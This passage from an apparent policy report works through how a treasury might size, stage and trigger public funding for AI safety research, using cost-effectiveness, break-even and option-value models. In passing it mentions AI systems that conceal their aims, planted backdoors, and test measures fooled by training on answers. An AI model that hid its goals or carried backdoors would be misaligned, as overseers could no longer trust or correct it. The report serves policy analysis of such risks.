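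Funders can also create capacity. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, a lack of talent and strategic clarity held back its early AI grants. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a students' side project that grew into MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. By 2025, it was planning to spend about $40 million on a five-month call for technical research, and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Its technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants that year, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. MATS is an encouraging example, but funders naturally feature their successes in such letters, and one success isn't enough to estimate a rate of return.

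### What a training programme produces

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, tried to calculate such a rate in 2023. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant as making models resist inputs designed to fool them. More able researchers and more relevant topics count for more, and later work counts for less.

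Suppose a $200,000 programme supports 10 undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working on safety for 58 years. Without the programme, they would work on something irrelevant to safety. Each student adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years, so the programme adds 11.6 research years, or 58 research years per $1 million.

The full model adds adjustments for ability, topic, productivity and people leaving the field:

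| Programme | Quality-adjusted research years per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | 19 |
| PhD student, funded for five years | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | 140 |
| Talented scientist, funded for one year | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 340 |

The best programme looks about 70 times as good as the worst, which suggests that choosing programmes well matters at least as much as choosing the size of the budget. But the inputs are first-pass guesses. The scientist's score depends mainly on assuming that the funder can find someone 10 times as productive as average and that the topic is 10 times as relevant as the standard one. Without those two assumptions, half a million dollars buys less than one research year instead of 84.

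The model also treats research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay. This discount and the adjustments for productivity and for people leaving cut the Atlas Fellowship's score from 340 to 4.7. Most of the rankings stay the same when the discount rate changes, so the model is more useful for comparing two training schemes than for setting a national budget. If the treasury applied the scientist's rate to £2.5 billion, it would expect more than half a million quality-adjusted years of research from a field of 600 people. Even if the field could produce that much, the model doesn't estimate how much risk a year of research removes.

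### Salaries or computing power?

Funders can pay for research done by AI systems as well as by people. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant to the alignment organisation Resolution worth more than four times the Alignment Project's whole budget. Resolution will spend it on salaries well above academic levels, chips for experiments, and tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for when someone uses their models. Resolution argues that the best models can now make real progress on alignment theory.

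If half of a £250 million budget went on computing, the treasury would need to find about 480 people a year instead of 950. In principle, it should keep moving money from salaries to computing until an extra pound would achieve as much in either. The best balance will depend on how easily researchers can check an AI system's work. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment, existing tests could score the agents' methods automatically, so a few people could supervise a lot of computing, whereas in Epoch AI's experiment people had to check everything. If a project has no reliable automatic test, a large computing budget may produce more claims than its staff can check.

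This mix is likely to change several times during a ten-year programme. Coefficient Giving allowed for that by guaranteeing Resolution $108 million and making the other $52 million conditional on hiring and computing needs. A government could do the same instead of fixing the number of posts in advance.

Buying tokens also sends public money to the companies whose systems the researchers are studying. Some companies give computing away. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for research on models that anyone can download, but researchers can spend the credits only on the company's own service. A public funder might therefore pay for independent computing when a project's credibility depends on it.

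### From findings to lower risk

AISI assessed every application to the Alignment Project partly on "actionability", and helped shortlisted applicants explain more clearly how their work would make a difference. These precautions are sensible, but they test plans rather than results. AISI announced the grants in February 2026, so the projects have had little time to produce findings, and developers have had even less time to adopt them.

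A method that makes a model slower, more expensive or less capable is harder to sell to developers than human-feedback training was, even if it works. Developers may also need to see it work on their largest models, which academics often can't access. Some research can help without developers' cooperation. For example, regulators can act if evaluators find that a model helps people make pathogens. But a funder whose plan relies on voluntary adoption should be able to name the team that would use the result and say what that team would have to give up to use it.

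Research may not reduce the risk even if it is adopted, and experts disagree about which kinds do. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* is mostly unenthusiastic about evaluations, interpretability and control (limiting the damage that a misaligned system can do), which together cover much of the field. It judges them by whether they would help people survive superintelligence, but a treasury also cares about misuse and smaller catastrophes, and better testing may be more valuable against those.

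### When public money replaces private money

A treasury should count only the difference its money makes. Cotton-Barratt, who wrote a series on research priorities for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recommends comparing what would happen with and without the extra investment. If a company would have found the same method two years later, the treasury should credit the programme only with those two years of protection.

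If AI companies would otherwise have paid for half of the work that the treasury funds, the work as a whole must remove twice as much risk for the programme to be worth its cost. A foundation that no longer needs to fund a project will probably fund other safety work, so little is lost, but a company might spend its savings on making its models more capable.

The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000, asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the right criterion, but applicants have an obvious reason to claim they meet it. The treasury could also ask AI companies what they already plan to do, and consider whether a project would benefit a company that paid for it. If Trout is right, public money is least likely to displace private money in exploratory work. Public money can also attract private money. The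 Alignment Project began with £15 million and raised another £12 million, partly from OpenAI and Microsoft, although some of the companies' contributions may have come from their existing safety budgets.

### Research that also speeds up AI

Some safety research makes AI more capable, and this can cost far more than the grant. For example, if the fast future has a 20% chance and the slow and middle ones have a 40% chance each, the expected loss is about £617 billion. The £250 million programme removes 0.6% of that loss, which is worth £3.7 billion. After subtracting the £2.5 billion cost, the net benefit is £1.2 billion.

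Suppose its discoveries also help AI companies automate their research, and raise the chance of the fast future from 20% to 20.05%. The expected loss is £2.8 trillion in the fast future, compared with an average of about £71 billion in the other two. The extra 0.05 percentage points therefore add almost £1.4 billion to the expected loss, which is more than the whole net benefit.

Companies spend vastly more on capabilities than one public programme does, so most of its grants probably won't affect the pace of AI even that much. But a single widely used technique could, and safety researchers sometimes produce one, as they did with human-feedback training. Faster progress would also bring benefits that the treasury's figures leave out. Any effect on capabilities matters too when deciding whether to commit resources in advance. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier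 Compute*, finds that in a model of one AI company, fixing safety's share of computing in advance has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability.

Reviewers can reduce the problem by asking who would want a result if safety were not a concern. Few product teams would want a better test for deception, but all of them would want a faster training method. The training method might still deserve funding, but its safety benefit would have to be larger.

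### Asking experts, as energy researchers do

Public funders of energy research also have to estimate what money will achieve before anybody has done the work. Researchers in Europe and the US have tried to help them with expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements. They ask each expert to estimate a range for the future cost of a technology, such as solar panels, under several levels of public spending. They then put these ranges into a model of the energy system to estimate the benefits and compare ways of dividing the budget.

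In *Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy*, Chan and Diaz Anadon (2016) developed a version that carries the experts' uncertainty through to the result. It also accounts for discoveries in one technology that help another, and for technologies that compete. For instance, cheaper solar power is worth less if wind power also becomes cheap. AI safety needs the same treatment, since two methods for detecting deception may prevent many of the same disasters.

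More research doesn't necessarily make the outcome more certain. Verdolini, Diaz Anadon and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions*, found that experts expected higher spending to reduce the cost of solar power but also gave wider ranges, with the good outcomes improving more than the bad ones. In an invented example, a larger budget changes an expert's range from 6–12p per unit of electricity to 3–11p. If safety research is similar, most of a programme's value may come from a small chance of great success, and an expert's median estimate would not reflect that chance.

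The choice of experts can also affect the estimates. Verdolini and colleagues found that experts' nationality and type of employer did not affect their central estimates for solar power, although earlier work on nuclear power had found such effects. *Energy Technology Expert Elicitations for Policy* (Diaz Anadon, Bosetti and colleagues, 2014) examined how combining online questionnaires with group discussions affects the usefulness of the answers. For AI safety, a treasury should include sceptics and people from neighbouring fields, because many of the best-qualified experts would be candidates for the funding.

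A bigger difficulty is that, unlike the cost of electricity, the share of a catastrophic risk that research has removed can't be observed. If the treasury asked 30 experts to estimate that share, nobody could ever score their guesses. The treasury would do better to ask about nearer results at each of its three budgets, such as "What share of deliberately planted backdoors will the best public method find by the end of 2029?" It could ask separately how likely developers are to use the method. The answers could improve the estimates for the earlier steps in the chain, but the effect on catastrophes would remain a matter of judgement.

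### Break-even analysis

When the effect of a programme is this uncertain, officials can calculate a switching value for it, as they did for the chance of a catastrophe. This is the break-even share, the smallest share of the risk that the programme must remove to cover its cost:

$$\text{break-even share} = \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{value of removing all the risk}}$$

For the £250 million programme in the fast future, this is £2.5 billion divided by £2.8 trillion, or about 0.09%. The treasury can do the same for each budget and each future, and for the mixture with a 20% chance of the fast one:

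| Ten-year cost | Slow | Middle | Fast | 20% chance of fast | Treasury's assumed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0.5 billion | 36% | 0.36% | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| £2.5 billion | Impossible | 1.8% | 0.09% | 0.41% | 0.6% |
| £10 billion | Impossible | 7.1% | 0.36% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

In the slow future, removing all the risk would be worth £1.4 billion, so a £2.5 billion programme would lose money even if it achieved that. With a 20% chance of the fast future, the share of risk that the treasury assumes research would remove is above the break-even share for the two smaller budgets and below it for the largest.

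Passing this test isn't enough to justify the bigger budget. Going from £50 million to £250 million a year costs another £2 billion, and to be worthwhile, that extra spending has to remove another 0.32% of the risk. The treasury assumes it would remove another 0.4%, so the increase narrowly passes.

Is 0.41% believable? Small percentages can sound easy to achieve, and few people have any intuition for the difference between 0.4% and 0.04%. A reviewer can make officials split the figure into claims that specialists can dispute. Suppose the £2.5 billion would go towards detecting AI systems that conceal their aims, and officials make these estimates:

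- Such systems account for 30% of the risk.
- The research has a 20% chance of producing a reliable detector.
- There is a 50% chance that nobody else would have produced one in time.
- Developers have a 50% chance of adopting it.
- If they do, it prevents 30% of the catastrophes that such systems would have caused.

Multiplying these together gives 0.45%, slightly more than the programme needs in the mixture. If the chance of adoption is only 10%, the share falls to 0.09%, which is just enough in the fast future but far too little in the mixture. In the middle future, even certain adoption would give only 0.9%, half of what the programme needs. Anyone confident of the middle future could therefore reject the programme without settling how likely developers are to adopt the research.

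Published estimates for the whole field offer a rough comparison. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* uses a central guess of a 50% chance that 2,500 researchers working for five years would cut extinction risk by 5%, which is an expected cut of 2.5%. The treasury's £2.5 billion would pay for about 9,500 researcher-years, so its proportional share of that cut is 1.9%, which is enough even in the middle future. But the low guess is a 1% chance that 10,000 researchers working for 20 years would cut the risk by 1%. The treasury's proportional share is then about 0.0005%, which is nearly 200 times too small even in the fast future.

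The two guesses differ by a factor of 4,000 per year of research, so they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much risk research can remove. A general-purpose calculator from the research organisation Rethink Priorities doesn't provide one either. In a discussion of *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, the calculator's developers warned users to take all its default assumptions lightly.

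A better check is to account for diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefits of working on it often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources. Suppose a solution will need total spending of between £1 billion and £1 trillion, and the amount is equally likely to fall within each doubling in that range. The range contains about ten doublings, so each one adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, although each costs twice as much as the one before.

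If the funders in the bulletin keep giving at their 2026 rate, they will spend about £13 billion over the decade. Adding £2.5 billion is roughly a quarter of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, so the programme would remove 0.41% of the risk only if doubling the field's spending would remove about 1.6%. In the fast future, a doubling would need to remove about 0.35%, and in the middle one about 7%. Counting AI companies' own safety spending would raise all three figures. Someone who thinks that doubling the whole field would barely affect the risk should reject the programme, and the effect of a doubling is easier to judge than whether £2.5 billion removes 0.41%.

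The logarithmic rule has exceptions. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of clearing a pile of rubbish, where each pound spent removes about as much as the last. Some routine testing may work the same way. Other problems may have no solution at any price, so research on them would remove none of the risk.

The share of risk that research removes may also depend on which future occurs. The treasury assumed 0.6% in all three futures, but in the fast one the important decisions might come after only two years. By then the programme would have spent £500 million, which on the treasury's assumptions would remove at most 0.2% of the risk. If the fast future has a 20% chance, this reduces the programme's average benefit from £3.7 billion to about £1.5 billion. Even if the treasury would cancel the remaining eight years in the fast future,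 the average cost would be £2.1 billion, which is more than the average benefit.

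## Deciding when to spend and when to wait

So far the treasury has chosen a budget on the first day and kept to it for ten years. But a government can change its budget, and within a few years it should be clearer whether AI progress is levelling off or AI is taking over AI research. A treasury that waits for that evidence could save billions of pounds if the danger proves small. But by then the important decisions may have been made, or nobody may have trained the researchers it wants to hire.

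### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the extra value a choice has because it leaves better options open for when decision-makers know more. The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper the economist Claude Henry published the same year.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains it with a piece of land that the owner can develop now or later. Development is permanent. If the owner leaves the land alone for now, they will learn what it is worth before they have to choose again. Let $D$ be the later value of developing the land and $P$ the later value of preserving it, with $E$ meaning the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Then

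$$\text{option value} = E[\max(D,P)] - \max(E[D],E[P])$$

The first term is the owner's expected payoff if they find out the values and then pick the better use. The second is their expected payoff if they pick the use that looks better on average. The difference is never negative, because the owner can always ignore what they find out.

For example, suppose developed land would be worth £5 million, and preserved land would be worth either £10 million or £2 million, with equal chances. An owner who has to decide before knowing which will preserve it, since that is worth £6 million on average. An owner who can find out first will preserve it in the good case and develop it in the bad one, which is worth £7.5 million on average. The option value is the difference, £1.5 million, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

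Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to companies. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a 10% discount rate, building the factory now is worth $300 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the company should wait.

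Waiting a year without learning anything would lower the factory's value by $27, to about $273. Learning the price before building adds about $114, which leaves the $86 difference. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the environmental and investment versions of option value, which Fisher had argued were formally equivalent. The environmental version is the value of learning if you wait ($114 here), and the investment version is the net value of waiting ($86). A funder deciding whether to wait needs the net figure. If the factory cost less than $642, the net value of waiting would be negative and the company should build at once.

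According to the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, waiting for more information has value only when a decision involves uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and an opportunity to learn more. AI safety clearly involves uncertainty, but it is less obvious which choice is irreversible and whether the treasury will learn enough in time.

### Delay can be irreversible too

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two opposing effects on when to adopt a policy to reduce pollution. The policy has sunk costs, which favours waiting because the money can't be recovered if the pollution turns out to be harmless. But pollution can also do permanent damage, which favours acting before the evidence is complete.

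The first effect can be large. In one version of Pindyck's model, the estimated harm from pollution changes at random, and a government must decide when to commit permanently to stopping emissions. With a 4% discount rate, no upward or downward trend and a typical change of 20% a year, the formula doubles the level of harm at which the government should act. Pindyck also cites Charles Kolstad's work on emissions that never disperse. If cutting them has no sunk cost, faster learning means that society should emit less at first. If there are sunk costs, uncertainty could either raise or lower the amount society should emit at first.

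A research programme has much smaller sunk costs than a permanent ban on emissions. If the treasury spends £50 million this year and then decides that the risk is negligible, it can stop, having lost £50 million. But if it spends nothing, it loses a year in which researchers could have trained students, built tests and found out which ideas don't work, and no amount of later funding can recover that time.

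Irreversibility usually favours starting small. *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels* (Viscusi, 1988) found exceptions, including cases where adding to an investment later carries its own fixed costs. A research institute has such costs because it needs secure computers, agreements with AI companies and senior staff who can judge applicants. Setting these up in an emergency would take time. Pindyck's earlier paper mentions hiring and training as investments that companies can't fully recover. A government that closes a team to save money will pay these costs again if it reopens the team.

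### What is it worth to know which forecast is right?

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before committing. With a 20% chance of the fast future, the treasury's best ten-year commitment is £250 million a year, which has an expected net benefit of £1.2 billion. If the treasury knew today which future was coming, it would spend £1 billion a year in the fast future, for a net benefit of £23.6 billion, and nothing in the others. Its expected net benefit would then be 20% of £23.6 billion, or £4.7 billion. A perfect forecast is therefore worth about £3.5 billion, far more than any forecasting project costs, although no real forecast will be perfect.

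Option value is different from the value of information, but Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that one sets a bound on the other. As Fisher explains, being able to postpone a project has value only if you expect to learn something, and the information has value only if you can still change course. If the treasury signs unbreakable ten-year contracts and then receives a perfect forecast, the forecast is useless. Holding money back is also pointless if nobody is collecting evidence about when to spend it.

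Information is also worthless if every possible answer leads to the same decision. Gan models an AI company that must decide how to divide its computing power before it knows how safety research works. Under one set of assumptions, choosing without this knowledge can raise the risk of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points compared with an informed choice. Learning whether safety work also makes AI more capable would eliminate that gap, but learning whether safety research is unusually weak wouldn't reduce it. A treasury could check its own uncertainties in the same way before deciding which studies to fund.

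### How quickly to spend a fixed sum

Some philanthropists think patient donors can do more good. A fund that earns 5% a year after inflation doubles in about 14 years, so a donor who cares equally about people now and later can buy twice as much by waiting that long, as long as good opportunities don't become scarcer or more expensive. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) cite earlier research estimating that a patient funder should spend only a little over 1% of its money each year.

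AI weakens this argument because the money may be needed by a particular date. Cook and Corlouer modelled a single funder who wants a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The funder can spend on safety research or on influence over how companies develop AI, and unspent money earns a return. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. As preparedness increases, the chance of success rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. A computer searches for the spending schedule most likely to succeed.

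The best share of the fund to spend each year up to 2030 depended on when AGI was likely to arrive and how hard it would be to make safe:

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 25% | about 30% | about 35% |
| 2040 | about 18% | about 12% | about 8% |
| 2050 | about 15% | about 10% | about 5% |

If the problem is hard and AGI is decades away, the funder should save, because spending a little now would barely raise the chance of success. If AGI is close, there is no time to save. With a £2.5 billion fund and a hard problem, the funder would spend £875 million in the first year if the median forecast for AGI is 2030, but only £200 million if it is 2040.

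These timelines date from October 2022. The shortest one left the funder about eight years then, but only about four by December 2026. Some forecasters now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, so the table doesn't cover their views. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders concerned about AI risk were spending at most 3% of their capital a year, but so much money has arrived since then that the estimate is obsolete. They also say that the model deals poorly with research by everyone else. Saved money can also be lost. The FTX Foundation, which they name as a major funder, collapsed within weeks of their article, along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it.

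In some runs of Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder receives a warning shortly before AGI arrives and quickly spends some of its remaining money. A warning that allowed it to spend 10% of its money over six months raised the model's measure of success by 36%, and one that allowed 20% over a year raised it by 56%. But the possibility of a warning also meant that the funder did best by spending more beforehand. Cook and Corlouer didn't expect this and could only speculate about the reason. For a government designing a reserve, the result is at least a reason to doubt that a good emergency fund would let it neglect ordinary research.

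Gan's model also supports early spending, over a much shorter period. It covers 18 months in which AI advances from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes. Raising the share of an AI company's computing used for safety by a constant amount reduces this to 58%. Starting with more than a third of the computing on safety and then tapering off reduces it to 51%, with the same loss to the company's customers, because safety knowledge gained early lowers the danger in every later month. However, a treasury can't hire experts as quickly as a company can move computing power between projects.

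### Learning about a risky technology

Two economic models deal with how fast society should adopt AI when it doesn't know whether AI is harmful. Neither is about research budgets, and a treasury could easily draw the wrong lesson from them.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, in which case some industries that have adopted it can't switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that there won't be one. For example, if people initially think there is a 10% chance that a disaster is coming, and such a disaster would have a 10% chance of appearing each year, then ten years without one lower their estimate to about 4%. In this model, the best policy is to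 adopt the new technology slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows.

Faster technological growth can make it best to adopt a technology more slowly. A more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Its future benefits would also be so large that a short delay would sacrifice relatively little of them.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however few industries adopt the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much this assumption matters. Gans calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harms show up only when people use the technology. Suppose AI brings a benefit of £1 in each period but, if it is harmful, also does £4 of damage in each period, and people can abandon it after the first. Without learning,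 they should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If using it shows them whether it is harmful, and they value the next period at 90% of this one, they should adopt it at any chance of harm below about 39%. The threshold is higher because learning whether AI is harmful can justify an expected loss in the first period. (The January 2024 draft prints this threshold with a sign error, and 39% follows from its own equation for the payoff.)

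If people can't abandon the technology, learning by doing makes optimists more cautious, while pessimists may adopt a little to see what happens. Learning in the lab never gives anyone a reason to adopt sooner.

In these models, adoption of the technology starts slowly because it may be dangerous and permanent. A research grant is seldom either, and slow adoption is useful only if somebody learns something during the delay, so Acemoglu and Lensman's result supports starting safety research quickly. Gans suggests that improving lab learning could be a good policy because it may be the cheapest way to discover harms. But laboratory tests can miss effects that depend on how millions of people respond to a technology, so some of the money should go to monitoring AI already in use.

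Gans also argues for funding designs that the market neglects, because by the time the leading design proves harmful, it may have advanced too far for anyone to switch to a safer one. LawZero, for example, is trying to build an AI system with as little agency as possible. That work would be of little use if it started after the switch became urgent.

Treasury officials can learn which forecast of AI capabilities is proving right by watching AI companies, even if they fund no research, but they have to fund some safety research to learn whether it works.

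### The treasury's staged programme

The treasury now considers a staged plan. It would spend £50 million a year for two years while it learns whether AI is taking over AI research. If not, the treasury would stop spending. If so, it would spend £1 billion a year for the remaining eight years. Officials assume that the whole plan would remove 0.9% of the risk in the fast future. Spending nothing for the first two years and then £1 billion a year would remove only 0.6%, because the treasury would have no experienced teams to expand. Spending £1 billion a year from the start would remove 1.2%, as before.

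| Plan | Net benefit in fast future | Average in slow and middle futures | Expected value if fast has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for two years, then £1 billion a year if fast | +£8.8 billion | £0 | +£1.8 billion |
| £50 million a year for two years, then £1 billion a year if fast | +£17.1 billion | –£0.1 billion | +£3.3 billion |
| £250 million a year for ten years | +£14.3 billion | –£2.1 billion | +£1.2 billion |
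| £1 billion a year for ten years | +£23.6 billion | –£9.2 billion | –£2.6 billion |

The staged plan does better than spending £250 million a year in the fast future and loses less in the others, so the treasury should prefer the staged plan however likely it thinks the fast future is. Compared with spending nothing for two years, the early £100 million removes another 0.3% of the risk in the fast future, which is worth £8.4 billion. The early money is worth spending if the chance of the fast future is more than about 1.2%.

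The 0.3% figure is invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. With a 20% chance of the fast future, the early spending would pay for itself if it removed just 0.018% more of the risk.

Committing to £1 billion a year from the start does better than staging only if the fast future has more than about a 58% chance. It gains £6.5 billion more than staging in the fast future, but loses about £9 billion more otherwise. This comparison is a little unfair to the larger programme, because the treasury could cancel that after two years too. It would then lose £2 billion in the slow and middle futures instead of most of £10 billion. Starting big would then beat staging if the fast future had more than about a 23% chance, or slightly less if the two years of work saved some lives. So most of the advantage of staging over a large commitment comes from being able to stop.

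A 23% threshold is very close to the published forecasts of rapid progress, so the field's capacity matters. Spending £1 billion a year would require more than six times as many people as worked in the field in 2025. If much of the first £2 billion paid people who couldn't do the work, the programme would remove less than 1.2% of the risk and the threshold would rise again.

Suppose the treasury starts at £50 million a year and has learned nothing after two years. With a 20% chance of the fast future, its best choice among stopping, continuing and increasing to £1 billion is to continue at £50 million, which makes the whole decade worth £0.7 billion. If the treasury can learn and respond, the decade is worth £3.3 billion, so the option to do so is worth about £2.6 billion.

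### Building a budget that can change

The treasury needs standing capacity, meaning the roughly 190 people that £50 million a year supports. Besides doing useful research, they would maintain the contacts and technical knowledge that a larger programme would need. Some should be good at choosing and supervising projects, because otherwise a twentyfold increase in funding would overwhelm the group.

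The treasury can also fund individual projects in stages. Suppose a project costs £100 million and has a 10% chance of producing something worth £500 million. If the treasury commits the full amount at the start, it loses £50 million on average. If the first £5 million reveals whether the idea works, the treasury can spend the other £95 million only if it does, and it gains £35.5 million on average. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) develops funding rules for research that a funder can review repeatedly in this way. *Dynamic R&D Investment Policies* adds that it can make sense to develop several projects even if only one will be used, because the funder can later concentrate on the leader and return to a backup if the leader fails.

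The second part of the design is a reserve. The treasury could ask Parliament to approve the first year of extra spending in advance, on stated conditions, and use that year to get approval for the rest. That way, it wouldn't have to put £8 billion in a bank account. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution works similarly, with part of the money conditional.

Then it needs triggers, which are observable events or measurements, agreed in advance, that raise, release or cut funding. They might look like this:

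| What reviewers find | What happens to the budget |
|---|---|
| AI invents a training method at least 90% as good as a human one it hasn't seen, or independent assessors find that a leading company's progress has tripled | Rises to £250 million a year within three months |
| Both of these happen | Rises to £1 billion a year as fast as teams can use it |
| For two years, neither happens and progress on several different measures is slow | New grants stop, and existing ones run to their end |
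| Funded teams keep missing their research milestones | The money moves to other teams or approaches |

The step at £250 million gives teams time to grow. The last row is there because poor research results aren't evidence that AI is safe. They may mean that the treasury chose the wrong projects, or that the problem is harder than expected.

On the treasury's figures, failing to expand spending in the fast future costs £17.2 billion in lost net benefit, while expanding by mistake in one of the other futures costs about £7.4 billion. After two years, the treasury should therefore choose £1 billion a year over stopping once the fast future looks about 30% likely. If it waits until most experts agree, it will wait too long. It makes sense for the rules to raise funding quickly and cut it slowly.

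A trigger can be wrong quite often and still be useful. Suppose the treasury's trigger goes off in 80% of fast futures and, by mistake, in 10% of the others. The staged plan is then worth £2.1 billion instead of £3.3 billion, which is still well above the £1.2 billion from committing to £250 million a year.

Finally, the treasury should set fixed dates on which someone must review the evidence and decide. Two years between reviews is too long. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about a hundredfold in two years but only threefold in six months. Ministers could review the triggers twice a year and publish their reasons whenever they override one.

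### How staged budgets fail

*Late triggers* are the most dangerous failure. Suppose all the important decisions in the fast future came at the end of the second year. The staged plan would have spent only £100 million by then, which might remove 0.04% of the risk, a benefit of £1.1 billion. Spending £1 billion a year from the start might remove 0.5% in that time, a benefit of £14 billion, if the field could use the money well. Starting big and stopping later if necessary would then be better than staging if the chance of the fast future were above about 15%. Anyone who expects AI to replace human researchers in 2027 should be very wary of delaying a response until 2029.

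Government itself causes part of the delay. AISI's 2025 settlement fixed its budget for several years, and the extra £120 million came only after a summer of incidents. Approving the first increase in advance removes one cause of delay, but new staff would still need security checks and access to models. The treasury could also prepare early by agreeing contracts for computing power that it can activate later and keeping a list of researchers willing to join at short notice.

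*Measures stop working* when models become too good for them or have been trained on the answers. A period without warning signs can then look more reassuring than it is. In Gans's version of lab learning, people become more confident when a laboratory looks for harm and finds none, and the better the laboratory, the more confident they become. Suppose the treasury thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. If a test would catch 80% of dangerous models, a clean result reduces that chance to about 5%. If it would catch only 10%, the chance is still about 18%. A trigger should therefore rely on several measures, and officials should start replacing each one before the best models reach its limit. If a measure fails and no replacement is ready, the failure should lead to an immediate review, not a funding cut.

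The organisations that run the tests may also have an interest in the results. If AISI's measurements decided its budget, people would have reason to doubt them even if they were honest. AI companies might want to look slower or safer than they are. Outside assessors could check the results that affect large amounts of funding, although METR's redacted report on Anthropic shows how hard it can be for the public to verify such checks.

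*Other departments may take the reserve.* Money set aside for an emergency looks idle in every year without one, and funding for pandemics has often faded once an outbreak is over. If the fast future has a 20% chance of happening, the staged plan is better than committing to £250 million a year only if the reserve has at least a 38% chance of still being there when the trigger goes off. A government that doesn't trust its successors to keep the reserve should spend more now.

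Making the reserve smaller and more useful may protect it better than a law against touching it. Some of the £50 million could pay scientists who work on other kinds of AI testing but have agreed to move to the programme if it expands. Pindyck's work on investment suggests that stability and credibility can matter more to companies than tax incentives, and the same may be true for researchers. A promising scientist is unlikely to leave a secure job for a programme that looks as though it will close after two quiet years.

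*The evidence may never settle the dispute.* Pindyck notes that people kept revising their estimates for problems such as global warming, yet there was little sign that the uncertainty would go away. Two years of data should show whether AI capabilities are growing quickly, but may be much weaker evidence about whether the result will be a catastrophe. In its plan, the treasury assumes that it will know which future it is in, including the 2% risk of death that makes the fast one so costly. The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to even one of its best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between its two camps.

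If the treasury still gives the fast future a 20% chance after two years, it hasn't reached the 30% needed to choose £1 billion over stopping. It may renew the £50 million and promise to look again, then do the same at every later review. Over ten years, repeated renewals would be worth £0.7 billion, compared with £1.2 billion for committing to £250 million a year at the start. The plan should therefore set a deadline for waiting, perhaps the end of 2028. If the advisers still disagree by then, the treasury should choose a longer-term budget anyway.

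## Choosing a budget without agreed probabilities

If the advisers still disagree at the deadline, ministers will need a way to choose a budget without relying on a probability for the fast future. Economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for this situation. All of them start from a table of plans and futures, but when applied to the treasury's figures, they give budgets ranging from nothing to £1 billion a year.

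### Avoiding the worst outcome

The simplest rule is maximin, in which officials choose the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. This makes sense against an opponent who will see the plan and pick the most damaging response, or when any result below some level would be intolerable. But it ignores every other outcome, even when the worst one is unlikely.

The answer also depends on what officials treat as an outcome. If they use the total loss, meaning the cost of the programme plus the value of the lives still lost, the fast future is the worst one for every plan. In that future, the total loss is £2,800 billion with no programme and about £2,776 billion with £1 billion a year. The smaller budgets fall in between, so the treasury would spend £1 billion a year.

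Now suppose officials use net benefits, as the treasury did when it compared its budgets. The worst future for every programme is then the slow one, in which the money achieves almost nothing. Spending £1 billion a year would lose nearly £10 billion in that future, so the treasury would spend nothing to avoid any loss.

Net benefit compares each plan with having no programme, so it leaves out the deaths that none of the budgets could prevent, which are nearly all the deaths in the fast future. A minister who asks for the cautious option therefore has to specify whether to be cautious about losing lives or about wasting public money.

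### Minimising regret

Regret is the difference between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best choice for that future would have yielded. If $v(a,f)$ is the value of plan $a$ in future $f$, then

$$\text{regret}(a,f) = \max_b v(b,f) - v(a,f)$$

where $b$ runs through all the plans on the list. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that people who can't assign probabilities should choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. This rule is called minimax regret.

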